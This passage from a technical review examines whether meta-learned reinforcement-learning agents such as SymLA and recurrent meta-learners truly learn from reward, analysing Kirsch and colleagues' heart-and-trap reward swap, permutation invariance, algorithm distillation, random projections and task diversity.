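Pedersen and colleagues keep much of the design but use separate sets of parameters for the input, hidden and output parts of the network. They also remove a random half of the possible connections at the start of each lifetime, which helps the units develop differently. With one set of trained parameters, their network learned three control tasks with different numbers of inputs and actions. They did not swap the rewards of two objects.

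### Bandits, extra arms and CartPole

Kirsch and colleagues also tested SymLA and the recurrent meta-learner on five kinds of two-armed bandit from Wang and colleagues (2016). The arms' reward probabilities were independent in some kinds and added up to 1 in others, which ranged from easy pairs such as 0.1 and 0.9 to hard ones such as 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers trained agents on each kind and tested them on all five, with 100 pulls per lifetime. The two types of agent did about equally well.

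A fixed preference earns no extra reward in these bandits, so an agent has to learn from reward to do well. Evolution strategies can produce a recurrent meta-learner that does this, at least in simple tasks that require it. The grid-world agent's failure is therefore hard to attribute to the training method or to a general inability of recurrent networks to use reward.

SymLA can also handle a different number of actions after training, because the experimenters only have to add or remove cells. Kirsch and colleagues trained it on bandits with 2, 8, 10 or 12 arms and measured regret, the reward lost over 100 pulls compared with always choosing the best arm. On twelve-armed bandits, an agent trained on eight arms had a regret of 17, the same as one trained on twelve. The agent trained on two arms had a regret of 4.2 on two-armed bandits, against 12 for the agent trained on eight, but it did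 much worse than the others when there were more arms. So SymLA could still fit its learning rule to the number of arms, even though its shared parameters prevented it from storing which arm was better.

SymLA also coped with shuffled inputs and actions in three classic control tasks, while the recurrent agent failed. In the most ambitious test, Kirsch and colleagues trained the agents only in a grid world and then tested them on CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart. This grid world had no hearts or traps, and the reward at each step depended on how much closer the agent had come to a target. SymLA improved during its lifetime on CartPole, and the recurrent agent didn't.

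The architecture only partly explains this transfer. Grid observations consist of zeros and ones, whereas CartPole's vary continuously, a mismatch that would have prevented SymLA from generalising. Kirsch and colleagues therefore passed the observations through a new random linear transformation in every training lifetime, which turned them into 16 numbers, each a mix of the original values. This gave the agent far more varied inputs than the grid alone.

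### Variations the experiment did not include

The test lifetimes lasted 500 steps, as in training. The recurrent meta-learner might have changed its choice later, but Kirsch and colleagues did not test longer lifetimes. A network's memory can fail when it runs for longer than it did in training, so a longer test would need a control run of the same length with the original rewards, to distinguish learning from memory failure. Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023), in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of such failure when they trained agents on 16 attempts at a version of CartPole and tested them on 32. Agents with an older type of recurrent network, the GRU, appeared to have overfitted to the training length. Agents with S5, a state-space model that updates its memory by a mostly linear rule, continued to do well.

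The rewards also did not change during a lifetime. Each swapped lifetime began with a fresh memory and had the new rewards from its first step. SymLA therefore had to learn which object gave +1, but it never had to unlearn anything it had learned from reward. Run and Ding describe how agents that learn in context can fail at this. An agent may keep imitating behaviour that earned high rewards before the change, or a long record of old experience may outweigh the new evidence. SymLA could pass Kirsch and colleagues' test and still have either problem.

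The experiment also used only two objects, so an agent that had learned only to avoid the heart and collect anything else would get +1 after the swap. If there were a third object that gave zero, that agent would divide its visits between the trap and the neutral object, while an agent that had learned the value of each would go to the trap. Three objects with different rewards also allow six assignments instead of two. An agent could pass the two-object test by storing two fixed policies and switching between them after a penalty, but it would need more than that to handle all six assignments.

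Kirsch and colleagues did not train the recurrent meta-learner on both reward assignments. Their comparison shows what changing the architecture can do when the training tasks stay the same, but not that the change is necessary. The bandit results suggest that the recurrent agent might have learned from reward if the heart had sometimes been the penalized object during training.

### Later work

As of 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the heart-and-trap swap with newer recurrent networks or state-space models, so the result still rests on the networks that Kirsch and colleagues trained in 2021.

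The nearest evidence on state-space models comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared S5 with an LSTM, an older recurrent network of the kind that SymLA uses for its cells. They trained both on six simulated control tasks, applying new random transformations to the observations and actions each time. S5 earned more reward than the LSTM. It also did well on some tasks outside its training set but failed to swing up a pendulum, a task with unfamiliar observations, actions and rewards. Lu and colleagues contrast their approach, which trains an unrestricted network on a much wider range of tasks, with restricted architectures such as SymLA. They did not test a reward swap, so we can't tell from their results whether S5 would go on collecting hearts after one.

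Kirsch's research moved in a similar direction. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer on a broad set of tasks and tested it on robotic control problems outside that set. Kirsch's dissertation, *Automating AI Research* (2025), arranges methods by how much structure researchers build into the learning algorithm and how much they leave to the training data. On this scale, SymLA falls between methods that keep backpropagation and networks that have to get their generality from data.

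The closest recent experiment is in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). A transformer agent was trained to control 10,000 variants of a simulated two-legged walker, which differed in features such as body shape and ground friction, and was always rewarded for walking. On new bodies, the agent still walked well, but it failed to follow the reward when the experimenters changed it to walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. As in the grid world, training required the agent to adapt to varying conditions but never to a change in reward.

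Grigsby and colleagues also built a hybrid agent that practised many objectives without reward labels during training. At test time, it could use the rewards it received to work out which one to pursue. In this mode, it kept improving on the new rewards for longer than a training lifetime, but it was noticeably weaker at ordinary walking. Like SymLA, it traded some performance on the training reward for the ability to follow others.

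The walker results are harder to interpret than the heart-and-trap swap. Training had never encouraged the agent to crouch or walk backward, so it might have failed because it had not learned those movements, even if it used the reward. In the grid world, reaching the trap takes the same skill as reaching the heart, and the recurrent meta-learner clearly had that skill.

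## When swapping rewards and swapping observations are the same test

Kirsch and colleagues remark, without proof, that swapping the rewards of the heart and the trap is equivalent to swapping the two input channels that show them. This is true in their grid world, and it affects how we should interpret SymLA's success, because SymLA's architecture already treats all input channels alike. To help show when the equivalence holds, the table describes four changes an experimenter can make at test time in the heart-and-trap world.

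| Intervention | What changes in the world | What changes in the agent's inputs | Which score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward swap | The heart gives −1 and the trap +1 | The reward input reports the new rewards, and the image works as before | The new rewards |
| Channel swap | Nothing | The heart appears in the trap's channel and the trap in the heart's | The original rewards |
| Sign reversal | Every reward changes sign, including any reward or cost for ordinary steps | The reward input reports the reversed rewards | The reversed rewards |
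| Altered reward input | Nothing | The reward input shows a number other than the true reward | The original rewards |

Altering the reward input is the only one of the four that misreports the reward, so it is useful for testing whether an agent follows the reward it observes. In Kirsch and colleagues' grid world, a sign reversal and a reward swap are the same because the only rewards are +1, −1 and 0. If the heart gave +2 and the trap −1, a swap would make the trap worth +2, while a reversal would make it worth +1.

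### Renaming the objects

Suppose the agent stands between a heart on its left and a trap on its right, and the experimenter has swapped their rewards. The heart channel marks the left square, the trap channel marks the right square, and going right earns +1.

Now suppose the experimenter has swapped the channels instead, and the heart is on the right. The heart channel now shows the trap, so it marks the left square, and the trap channel marks the right square. Going right earns +1 because the heart is there. The agent gets the same image and the same reward in both cases. The two layouts are also equally likely because the objects' positions are random.

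The general argument needs some notation. Let $s$ be the state of the grid, meaning the positions of the agent, the heart and the trap, and let $\sigma s$ be the same state with the heart and the trap in each other's places. Let $o(s)$ be the image, and let $\tau$ be the operation that exchanges the heart and trap channels. The equivalence requires that

$$P(\sigma s' \mid \sigma s, a) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \rho(\sigma s) = \rho(s), \qquad o(\sigma s) = \tau\, o(s)$$

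where $P$ gives the probability of moving from one state to the next after action $a$, and $\rho$ gives the probability of starting in a state. In words, exchanging the objects makes no difference to how the world changes or to which layouts are likely, and it affects the image only by exchanging the two channels. If the original reward is $R(s, a, s')$, the reward after a reward swap is $R(\sigma s, a, \sigma s')$.

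Suppose we rename each state $s$ in the reward-swapped world as $u = \sigma s$. By the first two conditions, the renamed states have the same starting and transition probabilities as in the original world. The reward is $R(u, a, u')$, the original reward. The image is $o(s) = o(\sigma u) = \tau\, o(u)$, the original image with its channels exchanged. This is the channel-swapped world, so for any agent, each history of images, actions and rewards has the same probability under either swap, and the agent cannot tell which swap the experimenter made.

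The best policy for the original task is therefore also the best policy after the reward swap, if we exchange the two image channels before the policy receives the image. That change alone would have returned the recurrent meta-learner's score in the swapped world from negative to its original positive value.

### Where the two swaps come apart

The conditions fail if the objects differ in anything besides their channel and reward. Suppose the heart reappears somewhere else whenever the agent collects it, whereas the trap ends the episode. Suppose also that a lifetime is ten episodes of up to 50 steps, and that the agent needs about five steps to reach an object. An agent that knows the original task collects about ten hearts per episode, or 100 in a lifetime. It can still reach a total of 100 after a channel swap, but after a reward swap it can collect only one trap per episode, so its best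 total is 10. Going for the trap is still the right policy, but an experimenter who compared the raw scores would wrongly conclude that the agent had adapted badly.

A small penalty per step makes the reward swap and the sign reversal different tests. Suppose each step subtracts 0.04, as in the maze of Duan and colleagues, and collecting either object ends the episode. An agent that reaches the heart in five steps then earns 0.80. If the experimenter exchanges only the rewards of the two objects, the step penalty remains, and the agent can earn 0.80 by reaching the trap in five steps. If the experimenter reverses every reward, each step adds 0.04. Reaching the trap in five steps now earns 1.20, but waiting until the fiftieth step to collect it earns 3.00, so the old policy with its channels exchanged is no longer the best one.

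In some tasks, the only reward is a penalty for each step. In Acrobot, one of the control tasks in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents* (Pedersen and Risi, 2022), a two-jointed arm has to lift its free end to a certain height, and the agent receives −1 for every step until it does. Reversing the sign would reward the agent for leaving the arm hanging.

The starting positions matter too, because if the heart always started closer to the agent than the trap did, the swapped task would involve longer walks. In an ordinary colour picture, no fixed exchange of inputs turns hearts into traps, so the experimenter would have to repaint the objects.

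### A pass that follows from the architecture

Tang and Ha (2021) give the standard definitions in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*. A function $f$ is permutation invariant if $f(x[s]) = f(x)$ for every reordering $s$ of its inputs. A function $h$ is permutation equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, so that $h(x[s]) = h(x)[s]$. For a learner, the property has to cover whole histories. If an experimenter exchanges two channels from the first step of the lifetime onwards, the learner's action probabilities must stay as they would have been:

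$$\Pr(a_t \mid \tau o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, r_{1:t-1}) = \Pr(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, r_{1:t-1})$$

SymLA meets this condition for every reordering of its inputs because all its cells share their parameters and none has a special starting state. The condition holds whether the cells start at random states, as Kirsch and colleagues describe in the text, or at zero, as in the code in their appendix. If the cells start at zero, all actions are equally likely on the first step, and the agent's random choice of action first makes the cells for different actions diverge.

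Kirsch and colleagues take the swap as evidence that SymLA has found a more general update rule. They don't say so, but the renaming argument also implies that SymLA's rewards must have the same distribution before and after the swap, at every step of the lifetime. The reward-swapped world gives an agent the same histories as the channel-swapped world, and a permutation-invariant learner does as well in the channel-swapped world as in the original. If SymLA can learn to collect hearts at all, it will therefore learn to collect traps equally fast. Its two reward curves can differ only by sampling noise, and a larger gap would have pointed to a bug or an asymmetry in the grid world.

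The architecture guarantees equal scores before and after the swap, but it doesn't guarantee good ones. For example, a recurrent meta-learner that always collects hearts could be combined with a program that tosses a coin at the start of each lifetime and exchanges the two channels if it lands heads. Averaged over the coin, this combination is invariant to the exchange. It collects hearts in half its lifetimes and traps in the other half, so it averages zero both before and after a reward swap. SymLA differs in that its rewards rise within a lifetime, which the original task already shows.

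A similar problem arises in tests of policies that control several agents at once. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (2026) compares a policy's outputs for normal and reordered inputs, putting the actions back in order so that each agent still receives its own command. A policy that gave every agent the same action whatever the input would be useless but would score perfectly on this comparison.

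The guarantee also requires less symmetry than SymLA has. SymLA can handle any reordering of its inputs, and the heart-and-trap exchange is just one of them. A network that shared parameters only between the heart and trap channels could pass the same test with the same certainty. Its weights could also store knowledge of neighbouring squares and of what each action does, so it would probably avoid much of SymLA's slow start. Kirsch and colleagues did not build such an agent.

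An ordinary recurrent network has no such guarantee, so the swap can reveal something about what it learned in training. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between architectures in experiments on Atari games and table football. A transformer that averages over its objects is permutation invariant by construction, whereas a plain feedforward network is not. Agents whose encoder doesn't treat the objects as an unordered set fail when the experimenters shuffle them.

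### Shuffled inputs in control tasks

Kirsch and colleagues tested the symmetry more directly on CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar. They trained SymLA and the recurrent meta-learner on each task with the observations and actions in their usual order, then shuffled both. The two agents did about equally well in the usual order, but only SymLA kept its score after the shuffle. CartPole's four inputs and two actions allow 48 combined orders, and Acrobot's six inputs and three actions allow 4,320.

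A network can succeed here without learning from reward. Pedersen and Risi trained one on the same three tasks. Its input side resembles SymLA's. Each input goes to its own small recurrent unit, all the units share their parameters, and the network averages their outputs before choosing an action. The network does not receive reward as an input. The table gives average scores over 1,000 episodes, each with a new random input order. Higher scores are better.

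| Network | CartPole | Acrobot | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared recurrent input units | 485.2 | −108.9 | −99.5 |
| Shared input units, no memory anywhere in the network | 496.4 | −118.5 | −104.8 |
| Standard recurrent network | 172.8 | −396.3 | −149.4 |
| Score in the usual order at which training stopped | 495 | −96 | −105 |

The network without memory can't learn during a lifetime, and it receives its inputs as an unordered set of numbers with no labels. That is evidently enough to balance the pole, though training rarely found such a network within the time limit. A good score on shuffled inputs therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned the new order, let alone that it has learned from reward.

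The standard network's average on MountainCar also probably reflects a mix of successes and complete failures, depending on the order of the inputs, rather than mediocre performance in every episode. The task has only two inputs, so a random order leaves them unchanged half the time. If the network scored about −105 in those episodes and ran out of time at −200 in the others, its average would be about −152 with a standard deviation of about 48. Pedersen and Risi report −149.4 and 48.3.

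Tang and Ha obtained similar results on a harder version of CartPole, in which the agent first has to swing the pole up. An ordinary feedforward network averaged 593 with its five inputs in the usual order and 38 with them shuffled. Their permutation-invariant agent averaged 472 and 471. It receives its own previous action but no reward, and it identifies each input from how that input changes over time and in response to its actions. This takes time, so the average fell to 407 when Tang and Ha reshuffled the inputs every 500 steps, and to 107 when they reshuffled them every 25 steps.

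Unlike the heart-and-trap channel swap, these control-task shuffles have no equivalent reward swap. A pole's angle and a cart's position behave differently, so an agent can tell them apart by watching them, and no change to the rewards would make one behave like the other. The heart and the trap behave identically until the agent collects one, so the agent can detect a swap only from the reward.

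### Reordered and unfamiliar actions

Shuffled actions are harder for an agent to handle than shuffled inputs, because it can learn what an action does only by trying it. Tang and Ha, whose agent can't handle shuffled actions, expected a solution to need feedback from the environment, including rewards. Pedersen and Risi handled them without rewards in CartPole by adding output units with shared parameters. Their network did well with its inputs and both actions in random order, as long as the order stayed fixed during an episode. In CartPole, the cart's movement shows which action pushes it which way. Performance got worse as they reshuffled the inputs and outputs more often during an episode.

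Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) studied larger sets of actions in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*. They modified Algorithm Distillation, the method Laskin and colleagues used to train their transformer by imitation. That transformer's final layer has one output for each action, so its weights can store what each action does. The modified version, Headless-AD, removes this layer. It gives each action a random vector, draws new vectors at every training step, and lists them at the start of the transformer's input. The transformer outputs a vector, and the agent favours the actions whose vectors are most similar to it.

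The main test was Darkroom, a grid in which the agent has to find a hidden goal cell. Each action was a sequence of three moves (up, down, left, right or staying put), which gives 125 actions. Sinii and colleagues trained on 50 of them and tested on five sets: the same 50, the same 50 reordered, 50 unfamiliar ones, all 75 unfamiliar ones, and all 125. Headless-AD's success rate averaged 0.87 over all the sets, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The original method did well on the 50 training actions but worse on reordered or unfamiliar ones. Training it on reordered actions didn't help.

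A random split of the actions makes this test easier, because different sequences of moves can end in the same cell. Sinii and colleagues therefore also trained on actions that moved the agent by zero, one or three cells and tested on those that moved it by two. Headless-AD's performance dropped slightly but stayed far above chance. It still has to try the new actions to learn about them, and in Darkroom it used an average of 57 different ones. *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations* (2025) describes it as an open problem to learn unfamiliar actions from only a few observations without further training.

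Sinii and colleagues call Headless-AD invariant to the order of actions by design. This guarantee seems weaker than SymLA's, because the list at the start of the input gives the action vectors in order, and a transformer that tracks position could in principle learn that the first vector always means the same action. The results suggest that it didn't, but because it could have, the reordering test is a little more informative for Headless-AD than it would be for SymLA.

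Sinii and colleagues also ran a test close to a reward swap. In 95% of their training bandits, the odd-numbered arms had the higher reward probabilities, and in the test the even-numbered arms did. Headless-AD did almost as well as Thompson sampling, which it had learned to imitate. But in the training histories, Thompson sampling chose each arm using only the rewards so far, with no built-in preference for odd or even arms. Imitating it does not require a transformer to store a preference for odd arms, so the training data favoured this result as much as the architecture did.

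### What failure on shuffled controls means

Kirsch and colleagues attribute the recurrent agent's failure on shuffled control tasks to over-specialisation. The agent might have stored the rewards, the effects of its actions, or the order of its inputs. Stored rewards can't explain the failure, because shuffling doesn't change what earns reward. An agent that has stored "keep the pole upright" still has the right goal after the shuffle. Kirsch and colleagues shuffled the observations and actions together, so their result can't distinguish between the other two explanations.

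The later experiments changed one thing at a time. When Pedersen and Risi shuffled only the inputs, their standard network failed, so relying on a stored input order is enough to cause failure. When Sinii and colleagues reordered only the actions in Darkroom, Algorithm Distillation failed, so relying on stored action effects is enough too. That agent could still find goals it had never been trained on, which requires using rewards. An agent can therefore learn from reward and still fail a shuffle. Other agents can cope with a shuffle without receiving any reward, as Pedersen and Risi's other networks did.

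In the heart-and-trap world, stored rewards and stored input order are the same thing. The recurrent meta-learner goes to whatever a particular channel marks. We can say it has stored that hearts are good, or that it has stored which channel shows the good object. No experiment in that grid world could favour one description, because swapping the rewards and swapping the observations produce the same histories.

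An experimenter could separate the two swaps by making the objects behave differently, for example by letting the trap wander while the heart stays still. After a channel swap, an agent that had stored the channel would chase the trap, and one that had stored something about hearts would go to the still object. Even SymLA could then fail a reward swap. Its shared parameters can't favour a channel, but they could favour inputs that don't move. Tang and Ha's agent shows that networks with shared parameters can recognise inputs by their behaviour. If still objects gave +1 in every training lifetime, meta-training could store that fact in SymLA's parameters.

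## How training data decide whether the agent can relearn rewards

The agents in the heart-and-trap experiment never trained on the swapped rewards. Other researchers have trained agents on data that occasionally included the test assignment, or in which the rewards kept changing. Their results suggest that an ordinary recurrent network can learn to relearn rewards if doing so helps enough on its training tasks.

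### A reversed bandit that training rarely included

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, built an odd-even bandit much like the one in Sinii and colleagues' later test, with ten arms and 100 pulls per lifetime. The odd-numbered arms were more rewarding 95% of the time in training, and the even-numbered arms 95% of the time in testing. About one training task in twenty therefore seems to have favoured the even arms, which would make the test assignment rare in training but not absent.

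One of the agents was RL², trained by reward. Another came from algorithm distillation, which trains a network to imitate a learning algorithm in three steps:

1. The researchers run UCB, a hand-designed bandit algorithm, from scratch on many training bandits and save every pull and reward. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average reward, larger for arms it has pulled less often, and pulls the arm with the highest total.
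2. They train a transformer to predict each of UCB's actions from the history before it.
3. They freeze the weights and let the transformer act in a new bandit, where its own pulls and rewards become the history.

The second step minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

where $n$ numbers the training tasks and $h$ is the history of observations, actions and rewards (not the hidden state, as in earlier formulas).

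Both agents learned in context on bandits like those in training. On the reversed bandits, the distilled agent did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² failed. Replacing RL²'s LSTM with a transformer generally didn't help.

An ideal Bayesian agent would not have failed here. Suppose each task has one good arm that gives a reward with probability 0.9, and the other nine give one with probability 0.1. If the training proportions are its prior, the agent starts by giving each odd arm a 19% chance of being the good one and each even arm a 1% chance. Each unrewarded pull divides an arm's odds by 9 relative to the untried arms, so after two such pulls, an odd arm is less likely to be the good one than an untried even arm. In a reversed task, the agent would need about a dozen pulls to give up on all five odd arms, leaving more than 80 for the even ones.

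RL² evidently learned a cruder strategy, which its objective penalized only slightly. In the same example, an agent that only tries odd arms loses about 0.8 per pull in one task in twenty, or 0.04 per pull averaged over training. Chen and colleagues' analysis of unbalanced tasks suggests that the common case can also delay learning about the rare one.

By contrast, UCB has no built-in preference for odd arms, and neither does Thompson sampling, which Headless-AD imitated. A transformer trained to imitate UCB therefore gains nothing by storing such a preference if it receives the complete record of pulls and rewards. The preference would help if the record were cut short, because the missing pulls would usually have pointed to an odd arm. In one of Laskin and colleagues' grid worlds, in-context learning began to appear when the context covered about one episode, and a near-optimal agent needed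 two to four episodes.

Two further comparisons suggest that the training data, rather than the type of network, decide whether an agent can relearn rewards. Laskin and colleagues trained the same transformer on the records of experts that had already finished learning. It did better than choosing arms at random on familiar bandits but failed on the reversed ones, presumably because an expert's record contains no exploration to imitate. They also distilled a learning algorithm into an LSTM in a grid world with a hidden key and door, and the LSTM learned in context too, though less well than the transformer. They did not report testing the distilled LSTM on the reversed bandit, which would have been the closest comparison with RL².

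### What improvement on a reversed bandit rules out

Jiuqi Wang and colleagues argue in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that memorised training tasks can't explain the improvement on reversed bandits. They suggest that the only plausible explanation is that the network carries out some form of reinforcement learning as it processes its context.

The argument rules out an agent that always pulls the same arm, because such an agent earns the same on average at every pull and its score can't rise. But a score can rise even if the agent ignores rewards. An agent that pulled odd arms for the first 50 pulls and random arms after that would improve on the reversed bandit, though only to the level of random pulling. The distilled agent came close to UCB, so such a schedule can't explain its improvement.

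A network could also get this result by storing ten policies, one for each arm, and using the rewards to choose among them. This is the hypothesis in Moeini and colleagues' survey that a network identifies which training task it is in. Since some training tasks apparently favoured even arms, all ten policies would have been useful in training. In a bandit with one good arm, choosing among these policies leads to the same pulls as learning which arm is best, so no score on this bandit could distinguish the two.

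The agent that improved had also learned by imitation, and Jiuqi Wang and colleagues say it isn't surprising when such an agent behaves like a learning algorithm. Their paper is about agents trained by reward, and the agent of that kind in the bandit experiment they cite, RL², failed.

Their own proof concerns a simplified transformer that predicts how much reward will follow from a given state. It does not choose actions. Its context lists the features $\phi_i$ of each state visited, the features of the next state and the reward $R_{i+1}$. With certain weights, each layer of the network performs one step of temporal-difference learning, a standard method for estimating future reward:

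$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \sum_i \left(R_{i+1} + \gamma\, w_l^\top \phi_{i+1} - w_l^\top \phi_i\right)\phi_i$$

Here $w_l$ holds the estimates after $l$ layers and starts at zero. The bracket compares the current prediction for a state with the reward that followed plus the discounted prediction for the next state.

This rule gets all its reward information from the context. Suppose there are two states, one for touching the heart and one for touching the trap, and each appears once in the context. Suppose also that later rewards don't count ($\gamma = 0$). One layer then sets the estimates to the observed rewards, +1 and −1. If we swap the rewards in the context, the estimates become −1 and +1. A network with these weights would pass any reward-swap test.

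Jiuqi Wang and colleagues prove that no weights achieve a lower training loss than these. Earlier work had found such weights by training on many randomly generated tasks. When the rewards are random, a network can't predict well by storing one set of values. But if every training task had the same rewards and dynamics, a network with stored values could do equally well, and the proof gives no reason to expect training to avoid such a network.

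### Rewards that reverse during a lifetime

Better evidence about agents trained by reward comes from neuroscience. In *Prefrontal Cortex as a Meta-Reinforcement Learning System*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) proposed that the dopamine system acts as an outer loop that trains the prefrontal cortex to learn by itself. To test the idea, they trained small recurrent networks on tasks from experiments with people and monkeys, then froze the weights.

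One task was a two-armed bandit whose reward probabilities added up to 1. The probabilities stayed the same in stable periods and kept changing in volatile ones. People learn faster in volatile periods, with each new outcome shifting their estimates further. The networks, which had trained on lifetimes with varying volatility, did the same with frozen weights. This happened in eight separate training runs. About 37% of the networks' units tracked volatility. When the researchers suppressed the two units that tracked it most strongly, the network learned more slowly from each outcome, so these units helped control its update rule.

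The earlier red-and-blue example shows why training on reversals has this effect if we let the two objects exchange rewards at any step. Feedback is still right 80% of the time. If the chance of an exchange is 4% per step, an ideal agent's odds against a reversal never rise above about 18 to 1 before the next outcome, however long it has been getting the results it expects, because the rewards could always have just changed. Two contrary outcomes in a row are then enough to make it switch. If the chance is 0.1%, it needs five. If the rewards never change within a lifetime, the agent's confidence can grow without limit, and after a lead of 40 expected outcomes it needs 40 contrary ones to return to even odds.

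An agent trained on lifetimes with constant rewards could therefore pass a test that swaps rewards at the start of a lifetime, yet respond very slowly to a swap in the middle. Training on reversals teaches the agent to discount old evidence. The agents that Run and Ding describe lack this ability, and their old experience outweighs the new.

Jane Wang and colleagues also say their account explains reversal learning in monkeys. In the monkey experiment, one of two targets gave juice and the other did not, and the two swapped from time to time. After a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other target also changed, before it had experienced that target's new reward. Inferring the second change from the first requires knowing that exactly one target gives juice at any time. A network can store this rule in its weights, as in the task adapted from Harlow's experiments.

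Stored knowledge of this kind speeds up learning as long as the rule holds. In another simulation, networks trained on bandits whose two reward probabilities always added up to 1 found the better arm faster than networks trained on independent arms. Both groups were tested on arms with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. But if both arms became poor at once, the rule the first group had learned would no longer hold.

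These networks were ordinary LSTMs trained by reward. Their results, like Kirsch and colleagues' bandit results, suggest that the recurrent agent in the heart-and-trap experiment failed because of its training tasks. However, the tasks given to these networks were also small, with two actions and no navigation.

### Random codes for the same tasks

Researchers can also leave the rewards unchanged and apply the random transformations mentioned earlier to the agent's observations and actions. In each training lifetime, a new random matrix $M$ turns the observation $o$ into $Mo$, and a second one changes the meaning of the actions. In the experiments by Lu and colleagues, the network received 12 numbers and produced two in every control task. It got no task label, so it had to infer the task from the rewards and the movement.

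This method, called random projection, would prepare an agent for reward swaps. Suppose we trained a recurrent agent in the heart-and-trap world with a new matrix $M$ in every lifetime, drawn uniformly from the orthogonal matrices (those that rotate or reflect the inputs without stretching them). If we exchange the heart and trap channels with the operation $\tau$ before applying the matrix, the agent receives $M\tau o$. Because the draw is uniform, $M\tau$ has the same distribution as $M$, so the exchange doesn't change how much the agent earns on average. A reward swap in this world is equivalent to a channel exchange, so the agent would earn the same on average before and after a swap, even though the heart had given +1 in every training lifetime.

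The guarantee resembles SymLA's, but it comes from the training data. It holds only if every test lifetime also uses a new random matrix and the trained network handles the swapped and original worlds alike in practice. The network may not do so, because it is trained on a finite sample of matrices and may not handle all of them equally well. The agent would also lose its head start, because it could no longer store which inputs mark the heart.

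Random projections help less when the test changes the task itself, as in the pendulum failure described earlier. Newer evidence comes from Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2026), in *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They used five tasks that require memory, trained each agent with one task left out, and tested it on that task with frozen weights, allowing 16 attempts per lifetime.

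Hayase and colleagues compared standard random projection with a version that makes its matrices by multiplying a few randomly drawn base matrices in different orders. For example, 256 matrices can be drawn independently, or they can be all the possible products of eight factors, each chosen from two base matrices. Products that begin with the same factors share part of their structure, which the researchers hoped would suit tasks with branching futures. The table gives average scores on the left-out task at the end of training, over ten training runs, for the two recurrent networks introduced earlier, the GRU and S5. Higher scores are better.

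| Left-out task | GRU, standard | GRU, related matrices | S5, standard | S5, related matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole without velocities | 2.10 | 3.63 | 2.28 | 3.35 |
| Higher Lower (guessing the next card) | −1.84 | 0.65 | −2.80 | −0.21 |
| Minesweeper | −1.64 | −0.89 | −2.06 | −1.63 |
| Repeat First | −8.24 | −8.21 | −8.11 | −8.11 |
| Repeat Previous | −11.61 | −6.81 | −11.43 | −8.05 |

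The related matrices helped on four tasks but made almost no difference on Repeat First, where the agent has to repeat the first item it was shown. The comparison also favours the new method somewhat. Hayase and colleagues tried products of one, two, four and eight factors and chose the number for each task by its score on the left-out task, whereas the standard method always uses one factor.

Some of these scores are low in absolute terms. When Lu and colleagues trained a network without memory directly on a hard version of Repeat Previous, it scored about −0.48 per attempt, which would total about −7.7 over sixteen attempts. If the totals are comparable, the agents facing Repeat First were probably doing little better than guessing, and most of the gain on Repeat Previous came from no longer doing worse than guessing. With standard projection, performance on the left-out task often peaked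 partway through training and then fell. For example, the GRU's best average on Repeat Previous was −7.66, but it had fallen to −11.61 by the end.

Random projection can encode a few tasks in an unlimited number of ways, but it doesn't add any new goals. An agent that has learned to decode its inputs and recognise which of those tasks it is in would do well throughout training but could still fail on a new task.

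### How many tasks, and how different

Laskin and colleagues measured how many distinct tasks algorithm distillation needs in the grid world with the key and door. The key and door are both invisible, and each can be in any of 81 cells, which gives 6,561 tasks. The agent gets +1 for finding the key and another +1 for then reaching the door. The table shows the results on a fixed set of test tasks. The third column is a calculation that assumes the researchers drew the training tasks at random.

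| Training tasks | Share of all tasks | Key positions included, out of 81 | In-context learning on test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 or 18 | Up to 0.3% | About 1, 9 or 16 | None |
| 37, 75 or 151 | 0.6% to 2.3% | About 30, 49 or 69 | Some, but poor overall |
| 1,212 or 2,424 | 18% or 37% | All 81 | Best results |

The best agents had trained on fewer than half of the tasks, but they had almost certainly seen every key position and every door position. Most test tasks combined these familiar positions in new ways. This is real generalisation, though it is easier than finding a key in a cell where no training task had put one. The agents trained on 18 tasks or fewer had to do that in most test tasks, and they showed no learning.

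More recent studies find a similar pattern in supervised prediction, where a model gets examples of a task in its context and predicts the next answer. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) compares transformers with two ideal predictors. A memorising predictor assumes that the current task is one of the training tasks, while a generalising predictor allows for any task of the same general kind. As the number of training tasks grew, the transformers shifted from behaving like the memorising predictor to behaving like the generalising one in every setting tested, including linear regression and drawing balls from urns.

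More data alone doesn't explain the change. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) keeps the total at 1.2 million training examples and divides them among 24 to 192 tasks, so the number of examples per task falls from 50,000 to 6,250. Increasing the number of tasks still narrowed the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, but it also made one of the two types of model less accurate on the familiar tasks.

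Memorisation is hard to detect from training performance. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), training error falls steadily whether task diversity is low or high, but as training continues, error on new tasks rises with a diversity of 10 and falls with a diversity of 100. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds separate thresholds for when a general solution appears and when the network also memorises individual tasks. The general solution can disappear as training continues, so a network that would pass a test midway through training might fail it later.

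None of these four studies trained agents by reward, so their thresholds don't carry over to recurrent meta-learners. A simple count of tasks can also be misleading, because the diversity that matters for a reward swap is in the reward assignments. The heart-and-trap agent trained on an enormous number of layouts but only one reward assignment.

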